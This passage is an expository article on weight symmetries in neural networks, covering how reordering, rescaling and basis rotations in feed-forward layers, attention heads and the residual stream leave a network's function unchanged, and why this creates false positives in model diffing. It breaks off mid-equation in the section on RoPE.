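# Weight symmetries and basis rotations: differences between neural networks that leave the function unchanged

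## What it means for two networks to differ in weights but not in function

A neural network is a mathematical function containing many numbers, called weights or parameters, that training adjusts until the outputs are good enough. The weights determine the function, but many different settings of the weights give exactly the same output for every input. The best-known reason is that the neurons inside a layer have no natural order, so reordering them along with their connections doesn't change the output. Hecht-Nielsen described this in 1990, and Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, survey the changes of this kind that researchers have found since.

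This rarely matters to most users of a network, but it is a practical problem in model diffing, the comparison of two networks' internals to find what changed between them, for instance before and after fine-tuning (a further round of training, usually on narrower data). Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trace the idea to a team at OpenAI in 2018 and compare it to software review. A reviewer reads the lines that changed since the last version instead of the whole program, and a safety auditor might do the same with a model. But renaming every variable in a program produces a long diff without changing the program's behaviour. A network's weights can similarly change without affecting its function, and nothing in the weights marks the change as a renaming.

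### Neurons and activation functions

The smallest network that shows the effect has two layers of weights. Each neuron in the hidden layer, which sits between input and output, multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products and applies an activation function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. The output layer then takes a weighted sum of the activations. In matrix form,

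f(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x),

where row k of W₁ holds the incoming weights of neuron k, column k of W₂ holds its outgoing weights, and σ is the activation function, which acts on each neuron separately. (Most networks also add a constant to each sum, the bias. It behaves like one more incoming weight, so the formula omits it.) A common choice for σ is ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z): positive sums pass through unchanged and negative sums become zero. Without some nonlinear step of this kind the two matrices would collapse into the single matrix W₂W₁, and the hidden layer would add nothing.

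### The parts of a transformer

Current language models are transformers, which contain layers like the one above and several other parts. The model first cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and an embedding matrix assigns each token a vector. That vector is the start of the residual stream, the running sum that each later layer reads from and adds to. According to a Bau Lab course page on transformers, this idea comes from Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Whatever one layer adds stays in the sum until a later layer adds something that cancels it. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector into a score for every possible next token.

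The layers exchange information only through the residual stream vector, using matrix multiplication. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) conclude in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that, in theory, no single coordinate of this vector should have special meaning. One could express the vector in different axes and adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, without changing the network's function.

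Two kinds of block alternate along the stream. Attention moves information between token positions. It consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head has four weight matrices. Writing xᵢ for the vector that the head receives at position i:

- The query, key and value are qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ, kⱼ = W_K xⱼ and vⱼ = W_V xⱼ.
- The attention weight aᵢⱼ, which is the share of position i's attention that goes to position j, is the softmax over j of qᵢ·kⱼ/√d_k. Here d_k is the length of a query, and softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that sum to one.
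- The head adds W_O Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ to the residual stream at position i.

W_Q and W_K determine which tokens a head attends to, and W_V and W_O determine what information it takes from them. Many models also use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on token position, so that the attention scores reflect word order.

The other kind of block is the feed-forward layer, also called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). It processes each position separately. In its basic form, it is the same two-layer network W₂σ(W₁x) as before, usually with a hidden layer much wider than the residual stream.

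Before each block, most models normalise the vector to keep its size under control. Layer normalisation (LayerNorm) subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. RMSNorm leaves out the mean and only divides by the root mean square:

RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = α·xᵢ / RMS(x), with RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d).

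RMSNorm with a single gain α for all coordinates, as Elhage and colleagues write it, is the same operation in every set of perpendicular axes. This is not true of LayerNorm, or of RMSNorm with a separate gain for each coordinate, which most released models use. This property determines whether a rotation of the residual stream leaves the function exactly unchanged.

### Two small networks with one function

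Take two networks, A and B, each with two inputs, two ReLU neurons and one output.

| Neuron | Incoming weights | Outgoing weight | Contribution to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | (1, 0) | 3 | 3·ReLU(x₁) |
| A, second | (0, 2) | 1 | ReLU(2x₂) = 2·ReLU(x₂) |
| B, first | (0, 1) | 2 | 2·ReLU(x₂) |
| B, second | (3, 0) | 1 | ReLU(3x₁) = 3·ReLU(x₁) |

Both networks compute 3·ReLU(x₁) + 2·ReLU(x₂), and two steps turn A into B. The first step swaps A's neurons, which doesn't change the function because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. The second step halves the incoming weights of the neuron that now comes first and doubles its outgoing weight, then multiplies the other neuron's incoming weights by 3 and divides its outgoing weight by 3. This doesn't change the function either, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for every positive c.

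The weights, however, look very different. Written as lists of six numbers, A is (1, 0, 0, 2, 3, 1) and B is (0, 1, 3, 0, 2, 1). The entries differ by 1, −1, −3, 2, 1 and 0. The squares of these differences add up to 16, so the distance between the networks is 4. A's weight vector has length √15, about 3.87, which is its distance from a network with all its weights at zero. The output of that network doesn't depend on its input, yet A is closer to it than to B.

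Distance also doesn't rank networks correctly. Raising A's first outgoing weight from 3 to 4 gives a network at distance 1 from A that computes a different function. Changing B's first outgoing weight from 2 to 2.1 brings B slightly closer to A, from a distance of 4 to about 3.98, but B then no longer computes the same function as A. Networks that compute the same function can also be arbitrarily far apart, because the rescaling factor c has no upper limit.

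### Parameter symmetry and orbit

The swap and the rescaling are both examples of a parameter symmetry: a change of a network's weights that leaves its output the same on every possible input. Write θ for the full list of weights, f(θ, x) for the output on input x, and g·θ for the weights after the change g. Zhao and colleagues then require

f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x) for every input x,

and they require it for every weight setting θ and every g in a group G, meaning that one can chain the changes together and undo each of them. Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, give the same condition without the group: a parameter symmetry is a map φ on weight settings such that θ and φ(θ) always define the same function.

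The orbit of θ is the set of all weight settings reachable from θ through parameter symmetries. For network A, the swap and the rescaling generate the orbit with incoming weights (a, 0) and (0, b) and outgoing weights 3/a and 2/b, for any positive a and b, and with the neurons in either order. B is the member with a = 3 and b = 1, listed in the opposite order.

A difference in weights or activations between two networks is functionally empty if a parameter symmetry fully accounts for it. All the differences between A and B are functionally empty. Two networks that were trained differently will usually have both empty differences and real ones, which change the function. For example, the variant of B with 2.1 in place of 2 has one small real difference from A and several large empty ones.

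The definition requires two networks to agree on every possible input, including inputs that never occur in the data. Suppose the inputs are pixel brightnesses, which are never negative. The linear function 3x₁ + 2x₂ then matches A on a test set of any size, because ReLU leaves nonnegative numbers unchanged. At x = (−1, 0), however, A gives 0 and the linear function gives −3. Two networks that agree on a test set may therefore still differ elsewhere, and proving that they compute the same function takes an algebraic argument like the one above. Zhao and colleagues use separate names for weaker symmetries. A data-dependent symmetry preserves the output only on a given batch of data, a distribution symmetry preserves only an average over the data distribution, and a loss symmetry preserves the training loss but may change the output.

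Two weight settings can compute the same function even if none of the architecture's known symmetries turns one into the other. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a single neuron ReLU(ax + b) with one input. It outputs zero everywhere both when (a, b) = (0, 0) and when (a, b) = (0, −1), but no reordering or rescaling turns one pair into the other. For tanh networks, mathematicians proved in the early 1990s that, under stated conditions, reordering neurons and flipping their signs account for all the redundancy. ReLU networks have no such general guarantee, so some of the weight differences that remain after removing the known symmetries may still have no effect on the function.

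### Three ways to diff two models

The most direct way to compare two networks is to subtract one's weights from the other's. The networks must have the same architecture, but the comparison takes little compute because it doesn't require running either one. For A and B, five of the six differences are nonzero.

Another method is to feed both networks the same inputs and compare their hidden activations. On the input (1, 0), A's two neurons give (1, 0) and B's give (0, 3). On (0, 1), A's give (0, 2) and B's give (1, 0). An analyst who pairs neurons by position would conclude that the first neuron has stopped responding to x₁ and started responding to x₂, although the networks differ only in the order and scale of their hidden neurons.

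The method that dominates recent work on language models trains a second, smaller network on the activations. The motive is that single neurons are often hard to interpret, because they respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover such directions. In the form that Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give, it turns an activation vector h into a longer list of coefficients z and then rebuilds h from them:

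z = σ(Eh + b), ĥ = Dz + c.

Training minimises the squared error between h and ĥ while a penalty or a hard limit keeps most entries of z at zero. Each column of D is a candidate feature direction, and the matching entry of z measures how strongly that feature is present. Shi and colleagues call these entries latents rather than features, because further evidence is needed to show that they correspond to anything the model itself uses. One can diff two models by training an SAE on the first and applying it to the second, but this assumes that both models express their features in the same axes.

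A crosscoder drops that assumption. It is a sparse autoencoder that works on several sets of activations at once, with a shared list of latents but a separate encoder and decoder for each set. Lindsey and colleagues introduced it for the layers of one model and then extended it to pairs of models. For activations h_A and h_B from two models on the same text,

z = ReLU(E_A h_A + E_B h_B + b), ĥ_A = D_A z + c_A, ĥ_B = D_B z + c_B.

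The training loss is the sum of the two squared errors and a penalty. Each latent's penalty is its activation times the sum of the lengths of its two decoder columns. A latent counts as the same feature in both models if one activation pattern works for both, even if the two decoder columns point in different directions. A latent with a long column for A and a near-zero column for B counts as specific to A.

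Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of the base model behind it. The latents fell into three clear groups: shared, base-only and fine-tuned-only. Each of the two exclusive groups contained between four and five thousand latents, most of which had no immediately clear meaning. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, later found that exclusive latents tend to be active unusually often and to respond to several unrelated things. Some of the exclusivity comes from the training penalty. Shi and colleagues report that the exclusive latents vanished in an experiment that computed the two column lengths jointly instead of adding them. Column lengths can also mislead across layers. *fmxcoders*, a paper at ICML 2026, reports that standard crosscoders spread their decoder norms evenly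 over many layers, even though only one or two layers on average drive a latent's activation.

Researchers have nonetheless used crosscoders for more than studying fine-tuning. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses them to follow features through successive snapshots of one training run. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, compare five-layer dense models with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, and find significantly fewer unique features in the mixture-of-experts models. The two kinds of model have different architectures and never shared any weights, so there is no reason to expect neuron 7 in one to correspond to neuron 7 in the other.

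### Where the false positives come from

Comparing two networks coordinate by coordinate assumes that coordinate k has the same meaning in both. Reordering neurons breaks this assumption by moving a neuron's role to another position, and rotation breaks it by spreading the role over many positions. Shi and colleagues illustrate rotation with two features that lie along two neuron axes. After a 45° rotation, both neurons respond to both features, although the features are still perpendicular and no information is lost.

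The same can be done to full-sized models. Elhage and colleagues took a transformer of 200 million parameters with the single-gain RMSNorm, drew a random rotation of its 1,280-dimensional residual stream, and multiplied it into every matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it. The test loss, about 3.02 nats before the rotation, changed only through rounding error, and by far less than it differs between two training runs with different random seeds. Subtracting the original weights from the rotated ones would still show changes throughout the model. Reporting these changes as a finding would be a false positive, because a diff is supposed to find changes in what a network computes, and these two networks behave the same on every input, apart from rounding.

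## List the function-preserving changes in feed-forward layers

The swap and the rescaling that turn network A into network B work for the same reason: both can pass through the activation function. Lim and colleagues give the general rule. Suppose M and N are invertible matrices with σ(Mz) = Nσ(z) for every vector z. Then

W₂N⁻¹σ(MW₁x) = W₂N⁻¹Nσ(W₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x),

so replacing W₁ by MW₁ and W₂ by W₂N⁻¹ doesn't change the function. Listing the symmetries of this kind means listing the matrices that pass through σ. For most functions that act on each neuron separately, according to Lim and colleagues, these are only the permutation matrices and the diagonal matrices, which multiply each neuron by its own factor.

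### Reordering, rescaling and sign flips

A permutation matrix P reorders the entries of a vector. Since σ applies the same function to every entry, reordering before or after σ gives the same result, so σ(Px) = Pσ(x). The inverse of P is its transpose, so replacing W₁ with PW₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ leaves the function unchanged, provided the neurons' biases are reordered in the same way. A layer of h neurons has h! orderings, which is more than 10¹⁵⁷ for h = 100.

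As with network A, multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by α > 0 and dividing its outgoing weights by α leaves the function unchanged, because ReLU(αz) = αReLU(z). Each neuron has its own factor, so h neurons give h continuous degrees of freedom. A negative factor doesn't work, because ReLU(−1) is 0 and −ReLU(1) is −1. Zhao and colleagues extend the rule to any activation function σ with σ(cz) = cᵏσ(z), dividing the outgoing weights by cᵏ. For the square of ReLU, k is 2.

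*Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks* (Nurisso, Leroy and Vaccarino, 2024) shows that, in networks with one hidden layer, any sequence of reorderings and rescalings amounts to one rescaling followed by one reordering. It also discusses why training leaves the rescaling factors unsettled. Under gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the squared length of each neuron's incoming weights minus that of its outgoing weights stays at its initial value. This difference is 1 − 9 = −8 for the neuron of A that reads x₁, and 9 − 1 = 8 for its counterpart in B, so gradient flow from a single starting point could not produce both. Real training takes finite steps, which breaks this conservation law, and it often includes weight decay, a penalty on squared weights. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter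 Symmetries* (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026) points out that weight decay balances the incoming and outgoing lengths.

Tanh doesn't allow rescaling, but it is an odd function, meaning tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. In a layer of h neurons, there are 2ʰ ways to choose which neurons to flip, and each can be combined with any ordering of the neurons.

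### Gated layers

Many current language models, the Llama family among them, use a gated feed-forward layer called SwiGLU. It has two incoming matrices and multiplies their results neuron by neuron:

f(x) = W_down(SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x), with SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ),

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Write gₖ and uₖ for the rows of W_gate and W_up that belong to neuron k, and dₖ for its column of W_down. The neuron contributes dₖ·SiLU(gₖ·x)·(uₖ·x). The last factor is linear in uₖ, so for any c other than zero

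(dₖ/c)·SiLU(gₖ·x)·(c·uₖ·x) = dₖ·SiLU(gₖ·x)·(uₖ·x).

Here c may be negative. A neuron whose activation is 3 in one model and −3 in the other may therefore contribute the same output in both, so the sign of an activation can't be interpreted without checking the down matrix. The gate weights can't be rescaled this way, because scaling SiLU's input doesn't scale its output by the same factor. For example, SiLU(2) is about 1.76, while 2·SiLU(1) is about 1.46. Reordering neurons has to move all three parts of each neuron together.

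The table below lists the changes that each activation function permits. Every row also permits reordering the neurons. Most of the entries come from *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026), which classifies every scalar activation function in a widely used software library. The last column matters for changes that involve several neurons.

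| Activation function | Permitted change to one neuron | Identity linking σ(z) and σ(−z) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | incoming × c, outgoing ÷ c, for c > 0 | σ(z) − σ(−z) = z |
| Leaky ReLU (slope s below zero) | incoming × c, outgoing ÷ c, for c > 0 | σ(z) − σ(−z) = (1 + s)z |
| GELU, SiLU, softplus | none | σ(z) − σ(−z) = z |
| tanh, softsign | reverse all signs | σ(z) + σ(−z) = 0 |
| Sigmoid | reverse all signs, if an output bias absorbs the constant | σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1 |
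| ELU, SELU, Mish, ReLU6 | none | none of these forms |
| SwiGLU | up × c, down ÷ c, for any c ≠ 0 | SiLU(z) − SiLU(−z) = z, in the gate |
| No activation function | any invertible matrix, mixing all neurons | not needed |

### Changes that involve several neurons

A layer with more neurons than its function needs has further freedom. Network A illustrates the simplest cases:

- **Silent neurons.** A third neuron with outgoing weight 0 adds nothing to the output, so its incoming weights can be anything.
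- **Duplicates.** Two neurons with incoming weights (1, 0) can share the work of A's first neuron. Their outgoing weights only have to add up to 3, so 1 and 2 will do, and so will 10 and −7.
- **Cancelling groups.** Two extra neurons with the same incoming weights, say (1, 1), and outgoing weights 4 and −4 cancel on every input.
- **Constant neurons.** A neuron with zero incoming weights has the same activation on every input. Several of them can trade contributions as long as the total stays the same.

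Even when two models have the same width, silent neurons can make their weights differ in ways that no reordering or rescaling will remove. If each model has a silent neuron, the incoming weights of those two neurons can differ by any amount.

Other groups depend on the identities in the table. GELU, which many transformers use, is zΦ(z), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Since Φ(−z) = 1 − Φ(z),

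GELU(z) − GELU(−z) = zΦ(z) + z(1 − Φ(z)) = z.

A pair of neurons with opposite incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights therefore adds a purely linear term to the output. Such a pair changes the function on its own, but several pairs can cancel one another. Theiss and colleagues use this to build two ReLU networks for the tent function, which rises from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0 and falls back to 0 at x = 1:

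ReLU(x + 1) − 2ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) = ReLU(−x − 1) − 2ReLU(−x) + ReLU(1 − x).

The left side minus the right side is (x + 1) − 2x + (x − 1) = 0. Both networks have three neurons, the fewest that can produce the tent's three bends. Every incoming weight is positive in one network and negative in the other, so reordering and positive rescaling cannot turn one network into the other, because neither can reverse a sign. The argument uses only σ(z) − σ(−z) = z, which is also true of GELU and SiLU, so the equation still holds when either replaces ReLU, although the function is then no longer a tent.

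These group changes preserve the function only at particular weight settings. Reversing the incoming weights of three arbitrary ReLU neurons will usually change the function. The strict definition from Zhao and colleagues excludes these changes because it requires one change that preserves the function at every setting. Theiss and colleagues count them as parameter symmetries and let one orbit contain networks of different widths.

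### Three operations on the activations

All these changes look quite different in the weights, but Theiss and colleagues prove that they have only three kinds of effect on the activations. Let H be the matrix with one row per neuron and one column per input, so that each row records how one neuron responds across the data. The authors call such a row a feature. Apart from reordering the rows, every symmetry on their list acts on H through a combination of three operations and their inverses:

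1. Addition appends new rows. Silent neurons, cancelling groups and constant neurons have this effect, and so do the pairs with opposite incoming weights.
2. Duplication repeats existing rows.
3. Scaling multiplies a row by a nonzero number. Rescaling and sign flips both have this effect.

Two equivalent one-layer networks can therefore have rows that match up to a factor, repeated rows, and rows that appear in only one network, so a neuron without a counterpart in the other network is not by itself evidence of a new computation.

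For tanh, and for functions such as ELU that satisfy none of the identities in the table, each row of a smallest possible network also appears in every equivalent network, up to a factor. For ReLU, only the boundary at which a neuron starts to respond is guaranteed to persist. An equivalent network may replace a neuron that responds on one side of the boundary with one that responds on the other side, as in the two tent networks.

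### A test for two ReLU networks

These boundaries also lead to a test for whether two one-layer ReLU networks are equivalent. ReLU splits into a bent part and a straight part, ReLU(z) = |z|/2 + z/2. A neuron with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weight a bends the output along the hyperplane w·x + b = 0. Group together all neurons that share a hyperplane, which are those whose lists (w, b) are multiples of each other, negative multiples included. For each hyperplane q, add up

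β_q = Σⱼ ‖(wⱼ, bⱼ)‖·aⱼ,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The straight parts add up to r(x) = ½Σⱼ aⱼ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ), plus whatever the constant neurons contribute. Theiss and colleagues prove that two networks are equivalent under the listed symmetries exactly when they have the same β_q for every hyperplane and the same r. A hyperplane that one network lacks counts as β_q = 0.

Networks A and B pass the test, and two altered versions fail it:

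| Network | β for x₁ = 0 | β for x₂ = 0 | r(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1·3 = 3 | 2·1 = 2 | (3x₁ + 2x₂)/2 |
| B | 3·1 = 3 | 1·2 = 2 | (3x₁ + 2x₂)/2 |
| B with outgoing weight 2.1 in place of 2 | 3 | 2.1 | (3x₁ + 2.1x₂)/2 |
| A with incoming weights (−1, 0) in place of (1, 0) | 3 | 2 | (−3x₁ + 2x₂)/2 |

The last row shows why r is necessary. The altered network bends in the same places and by the same amounts as A, but its first neuron responds to negative x₁ instead of positive x₁.

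### Same function, different similarity matrices

One way to compare networks without matching their neurons is to use the representational similarity matrix HᵀH, which contains the inner product of the hidden activations for each pair of inputs. Reordering the neurons leaves this matrix unchanged. Neuroscientists use such matrices to compare artificial networks with brain recordings, usually by correlating the entries above the diagonal. Theiss and colleagues tested whether this comparison distinguishes networks that compute the same function from networks that compute different ones.

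They trained 1,000 ReLU networks with two hidden neurons, from random starting weights, on XOR. The network gets two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 1 or −1, and should output 1 if the signs differ and 0 if they agree. Of these networks, 296 reached a loss below 10⁻¹². If we ignore differences in neuron order and scale, these fall into six clusters of 88, 83, 34, 34, 32 and 25 networks. The clusters form two families of three. In the diagonal family the output depends only on x₂ − x₁, and in the anti-diagonal family only on x₁ + x₂. Both families classify all four input pairs correctly but compute different functions on other inputs, and the two families' similarity matrices are nearly uncorrelated.

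Adding silent neurons, duplicating them and scaling them up produced networks that computed exactly the same function but had nearly uncorrelated similarity matrices. The same method also produced networks with different functions and highly correlated matrices.

The formulas that Theiss and colleagues give for the clusters let us work out a small example by hand. One diagonal solution has the hidden neurons ReLU(u) and ReLU(u + √2), with u = (x₂ − x₁)/√2. Its similarities for the six pairs among the points (−1, −1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (1, 1) are 0, 4, 2, 0, 0 and 4. An anti-diagonal solution with the hidden neurons ReLU(v + √2) and ReLU(v), where v = (x₁ + x₂)/√2, gives 0, 0, 0, 2, 4 and 4. The correlation between the two lists is −0.03. If we add the neuron ReLU(v + √2) to the diagonal network, with its incoming weights and bias multiplied by 10 and its outgoing weight set to zero, the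 function stays exactly the same, but the similarities become 0, 4, 2, 200, 400 and 404. Their correlation with the original network's similarities is about −0.02, while their correlation with the anti-diagonal network's is above 0.99, so the added neuron makes the network look like a different solution.

For ReLU and related activation functions, Theiss and colleagues prove that each neuron added to a layer widens the range of similarity scores possible for a single function, up to a limit that doesn't depend on the function. If the test inputs are affinely independent (no input is a weighted average of the others, even with negative weights), the scores can come arbitrarily close to both 1 and −1 for any reference matrix. With P inputs, P(P − 1)/2 − 1 neurons beyond the minimum are enough, or 4,949 for 100 inputs.

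The networks with the same function but uncorrelated similarity matrices were constructed deliberately, so the experiment shows that such networks are possible, not that training usually produces them. Theory also gives a reason to expect less variety in practice. Under stated conditions, all equivalent ReLU networks of a given width that have the smallest sum of squared weights and biases share the same similarity matrix. Silent and cancelling neurons contribute nothing to this matrix, and each hyperplane contributes in proportion to the size of β_q. For A and B the smallest sum is 2·(3 + 2) = 10, while both networks as given have 15. All six XOR solutions meet the conditions, but the tent function does not. It has two different minimum-norm matrices at widths 3 to 5, and a continuous family of them from width 6 onwards. Weight decay pushes training towards small norms, but the theorem applies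 only to exact minima, and a network that stops short of one may keep some of its silent activity.

### Is the list complete?

Which changes belong on the list depends on whether a change has to work at every weight setting or only at the one in question. Deng and colleagues prove that positive rescaling and permutation are the only changes that work at every setting in ReLU and leaky ReLU networks. Their result covers fully connected, convolutional and residual architectures, but only for quasianalytic maps, which are so smooth that their behaviour near one point determines them everywhere. Some condition of this kind is necessary, because a map that swaps the weights of A and B and leaves every other setting alone also preserves the function but is no use as a general rule.

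Deng and colleagues also measure how much redundancy the two symmetries account for. They count how many functions are needed to approximate, within an error ε, every function an architecture can compute. For S parameters and H rescalable neurons, this number grows like (1/ε)^(S − H), and in general no smaller exponent is possible. A network shaped like A but with biases has nine parameters and two rescalable neurons, so its exponent is seven. Rescaling can change every weight in a wide layer, but it accounts for only a small share of the dimensions, because each neuron has one free factor and perhaps thousands of weights.

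Comparing two particular models requires a stronger result, because a theorem about maps of the whole parameter space doesn't exclude coincidences such as the two tent networks. The early result for tanh networks, which leaves only reordering and sign flips, is of this stronger kind. Sussmann (1992) proved it for networks with one hidden layer and one output, provided that no neuron is superfluous and no two neurons could merge into one. This condition excludes silent neurons and duplicates.

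For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the test with β_q and r shows that any two networks computing the same function are equivalent under the listed symmetries, provided the list includes the groups. At a point on hyperplane q that lies on no other hyperplane, the slope of the output jumps by an amount proportional to β_q. Two networks that compute the same function must have the same jumps, so all their β_q agree, and then r agrees as well. The tent function shows that reordering and rescaling alone are not enough. Theiss and colleagues analyze only networks with one hidden layer and do not claim completeness for other activation functions.

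It is harder to predict whether deeper ReLU networks have symmetries other than reordering and rescaling neurons. For every architecture whose layers never widen from input to output, Phuong and Lampert (2020) constructed a network whose function determines its weights up to reordering and rescaling. Their proof does not show that a given trained network has this property. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) proved a similar existence result for architectures in which no layer is narrower than the input, and described several ways in which additional, "hidden" symmetries arise. In their experiments on randomly initialised networks, the probability of having no hidden symmetries fell towards zero as depth increased and rose towards one as width and input dimension increased.

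A second hidden layer is enough to produce a hidden symmetry. The inputs to that layer are ReLU outputs, so they are never negative. A neuron there with only negative incoming weights and no bias always outputs zero, so its outgoing weights can take any value, and its incoming weights can change freely as long as they stay negative. Two neurons with only positive incoming weights never reach the flat part of ReLU, so together they act as a linear layer. Any invertible 2×2 matrix that keeps those incoming weights positive can mix the two neurons if its inverse is applied to their outgoing weights. Unlike the symmetries of the tent networks, these don't depend on an exact coincidence between weights, so they survive small changes to the incoming weights. A diff would show these differences even after a perfect reordering and rescaling.

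GELU and SiLU are not exactly zero or exactly linear over any range, so this mechanism doesn't give exact symmetries in layers that use them. Both functions are close to zero for large negative sums and close to linear for large positive ones. Large changes to the weights of neurons whose sums stay in these ranges can therefore have very little effect on the output, but an exact equivalence test would still count them as changes to the function.

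## List the function-preserving changes in attention heads and the residual stream

The activation function mostly limits the symmetries of a feed-forward layer to reordering and rescaling. An attention head has no activation function between its query and key matrices or between its value and output matrices, and the residual stream passes through only a normalisation layer before reaching the matrices that read from it. Attention heads and the residual stream therefore also allow function-preserving changes that mix coordinates.

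### Invertible matrices inside a head

An attention layer sums the outputs of its heads, so reordering the heads leaves its function unchanged as long as each head keeps its own query, key, value and output matrices.

There is more freedom inside each head. Apart from the constant factor 1/√d_k, the score between positions i and j is

qᵢ·kⱼ = xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ.

The query and key matrices enter only through the QK product W_QᵀW_K. Take any invertible matrix S with as many rows and columns as the head has dimensions, replace W_Q with SW_Q, and replace W_K with S⁻ᵀW_K, where S⁻ᵀ is the inverse of the transpose of S. The product stays the same:

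(SW_Q)ᵀ(S⁻ᵀW_K) = W_QᵀSᵀS⁻ᵀW_K = W_QᵀW_K.

For example, suppose a two-dimensional head produces the query (1, 2) and the key (2, 1), whose inner product is 4. Multiplying the query by S = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] gives (3, 2), and multiplying the key by the inverse transpose of S gives (2, −1). The inner product is still 6 − 2 = 4.

The same argument works for values. The head adds W_O Σⱼ aᵢⱼW_V xⱼ to the stream. This sum depends on W_V and W_O only through the OV product W_O W_V, so replacing W_V with TW_V and W_O with W_O T⁻¹ leaves it unchanged for any invertible T. S and T can be chosen independently of each other, and separately for each head in each layer. Morrow (2026) calculates in *Multi-Head Self Attention Is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* that this makes 1/(2H) of an attention layer's weights redundant when the head dimension is the stream's width divided by the number of heads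 H, as is usual. For a layer with 12 heads, the redundant share is 1/24.

Query and key biases must change with their matrices, to Sb_Q and S⁻ᵀb_K. Morrow also points out that the key bias is redundant in heads without RoPE, and the value bias is redundant with or without it. Without RoPE, the key bias adds the same amount, qᵢ·b_K, to all the scores of position i, and softmax ignores a constant added to every score, so a difference in key biases doesn't affect the function. With RoPE it can, because the rotation makes the bias's contribution depend on position j. The value bias contributes the same vector W_O b_V on every input because attention weights sum to one, and the layer's output bias can supply that vector instead.

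Training can create differences of this kind. Under gradient flow, the matrix W_QW_Qᵀ − W_KW_Kᵀ stays constant, much like the difference in squared lengths for a ReLU neuron. Morrow trained small character-level models on Shakespeare for 5,000 steps and tracked the size of this matrix. It stayed constant under plain stochastic gradient descent, decreased slowly with weight decay, and drifted under AdamW, which is widely used to train language models. In another AdamW run, Morrow moved every head back to a balanced point of its orbit every 200 steps, and the overall loss was no different. These are single runs of a very small model, but the drift under AdamW is expected because AdamW scales each weight's update separately and therefore depends on the choice of axes.

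In *Gauge Quant*, Bento and Seabra (2026) tested rotations in larger models. They learned rotations for the values in each head and, for the feed-forward layers, rotations that the model has to apply at run time. They compared the rotated models with unrotated controls that had the same fine-tuning. At 16-bit precision, perplexity (a measure of prediction error on text) was the same with and without the rotations: 9.56 for Qwen-2.5 0.5B and 4.08 for LLaMA-2 7B. With weights rounded to 4 bits, Qwen's perplexity was 27.69 without the rotations and 16.76 with them, and LLaMA's was 13.22 without and 5.45 with. Rounding acts on each coordinate separately, so two models on the same orbit can compute different functions after quantisation.

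### What RoPE rules out

RoPE puts a rotation between the query and the key. It divides the head's coordinates into pairs and turns pair k by the angle mφₖ at position m. If R_m is the block-diagonal matrix of these turns, the score becomes

(R_i qᵢ)·(R_j kⱼ) = xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ R_{j−i} W_K xⱼ.

The matrix S no longer cancels with its inverse, because R_{j−i} stands between them. In the example above, suppose the distance between the two tokens makes R_{j−i} a quarter turn. It takes the original key (2, 1) to (−1, 2), which gives a score of 3 with the query (1, 2). It takes the altered key (2, −1) to (1, 2), which gives a score of 7 with the altered query (3, 2). The two heads have the same QK product and would give the same score if the tokens were at the same position, but they compute different functions. In models with RoPE, two heads with equal QK products can therefore attend differently.

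To find which changes survive, replace W_Q with AW_Q and W_K with BW_K. If both matrices have full rank, the scores stay the same for all inputs only if

AᵀR_nB = R_n for every offset n.

The offset n = 1 gives R₁B = A⁻ᵀR₁. Substituting this into the equation for n = 2 gives AᵀR₁A⁻ᵀR₁ = R₁R₁, since R₂ = R₁R₁. Therefore AᵀR₁ = R₁Aᵀ, so Aᵀ must commute with the rotation R₁, and B must equal A⁻ᵀ, as before.

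Few matrices commute with R₁. In the original scheme, the angles φₖ run from 1 radian down to about 0.0001, and no two are equal. Consider the 2×2 block X of Aᵀ that connects pair l to pair k. It has to satisfy X·Rot(φₗ) = Rot(φₖ)·X, and when the two rotations have no eigenvalue in common, the only solution is X = 0. Different pairs therefore can't mix. Within one pair, a 2×2 matrix that commutes with a rotation (other than a half turn or no turn at all) has the form

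[[a, −b], [b, a]],

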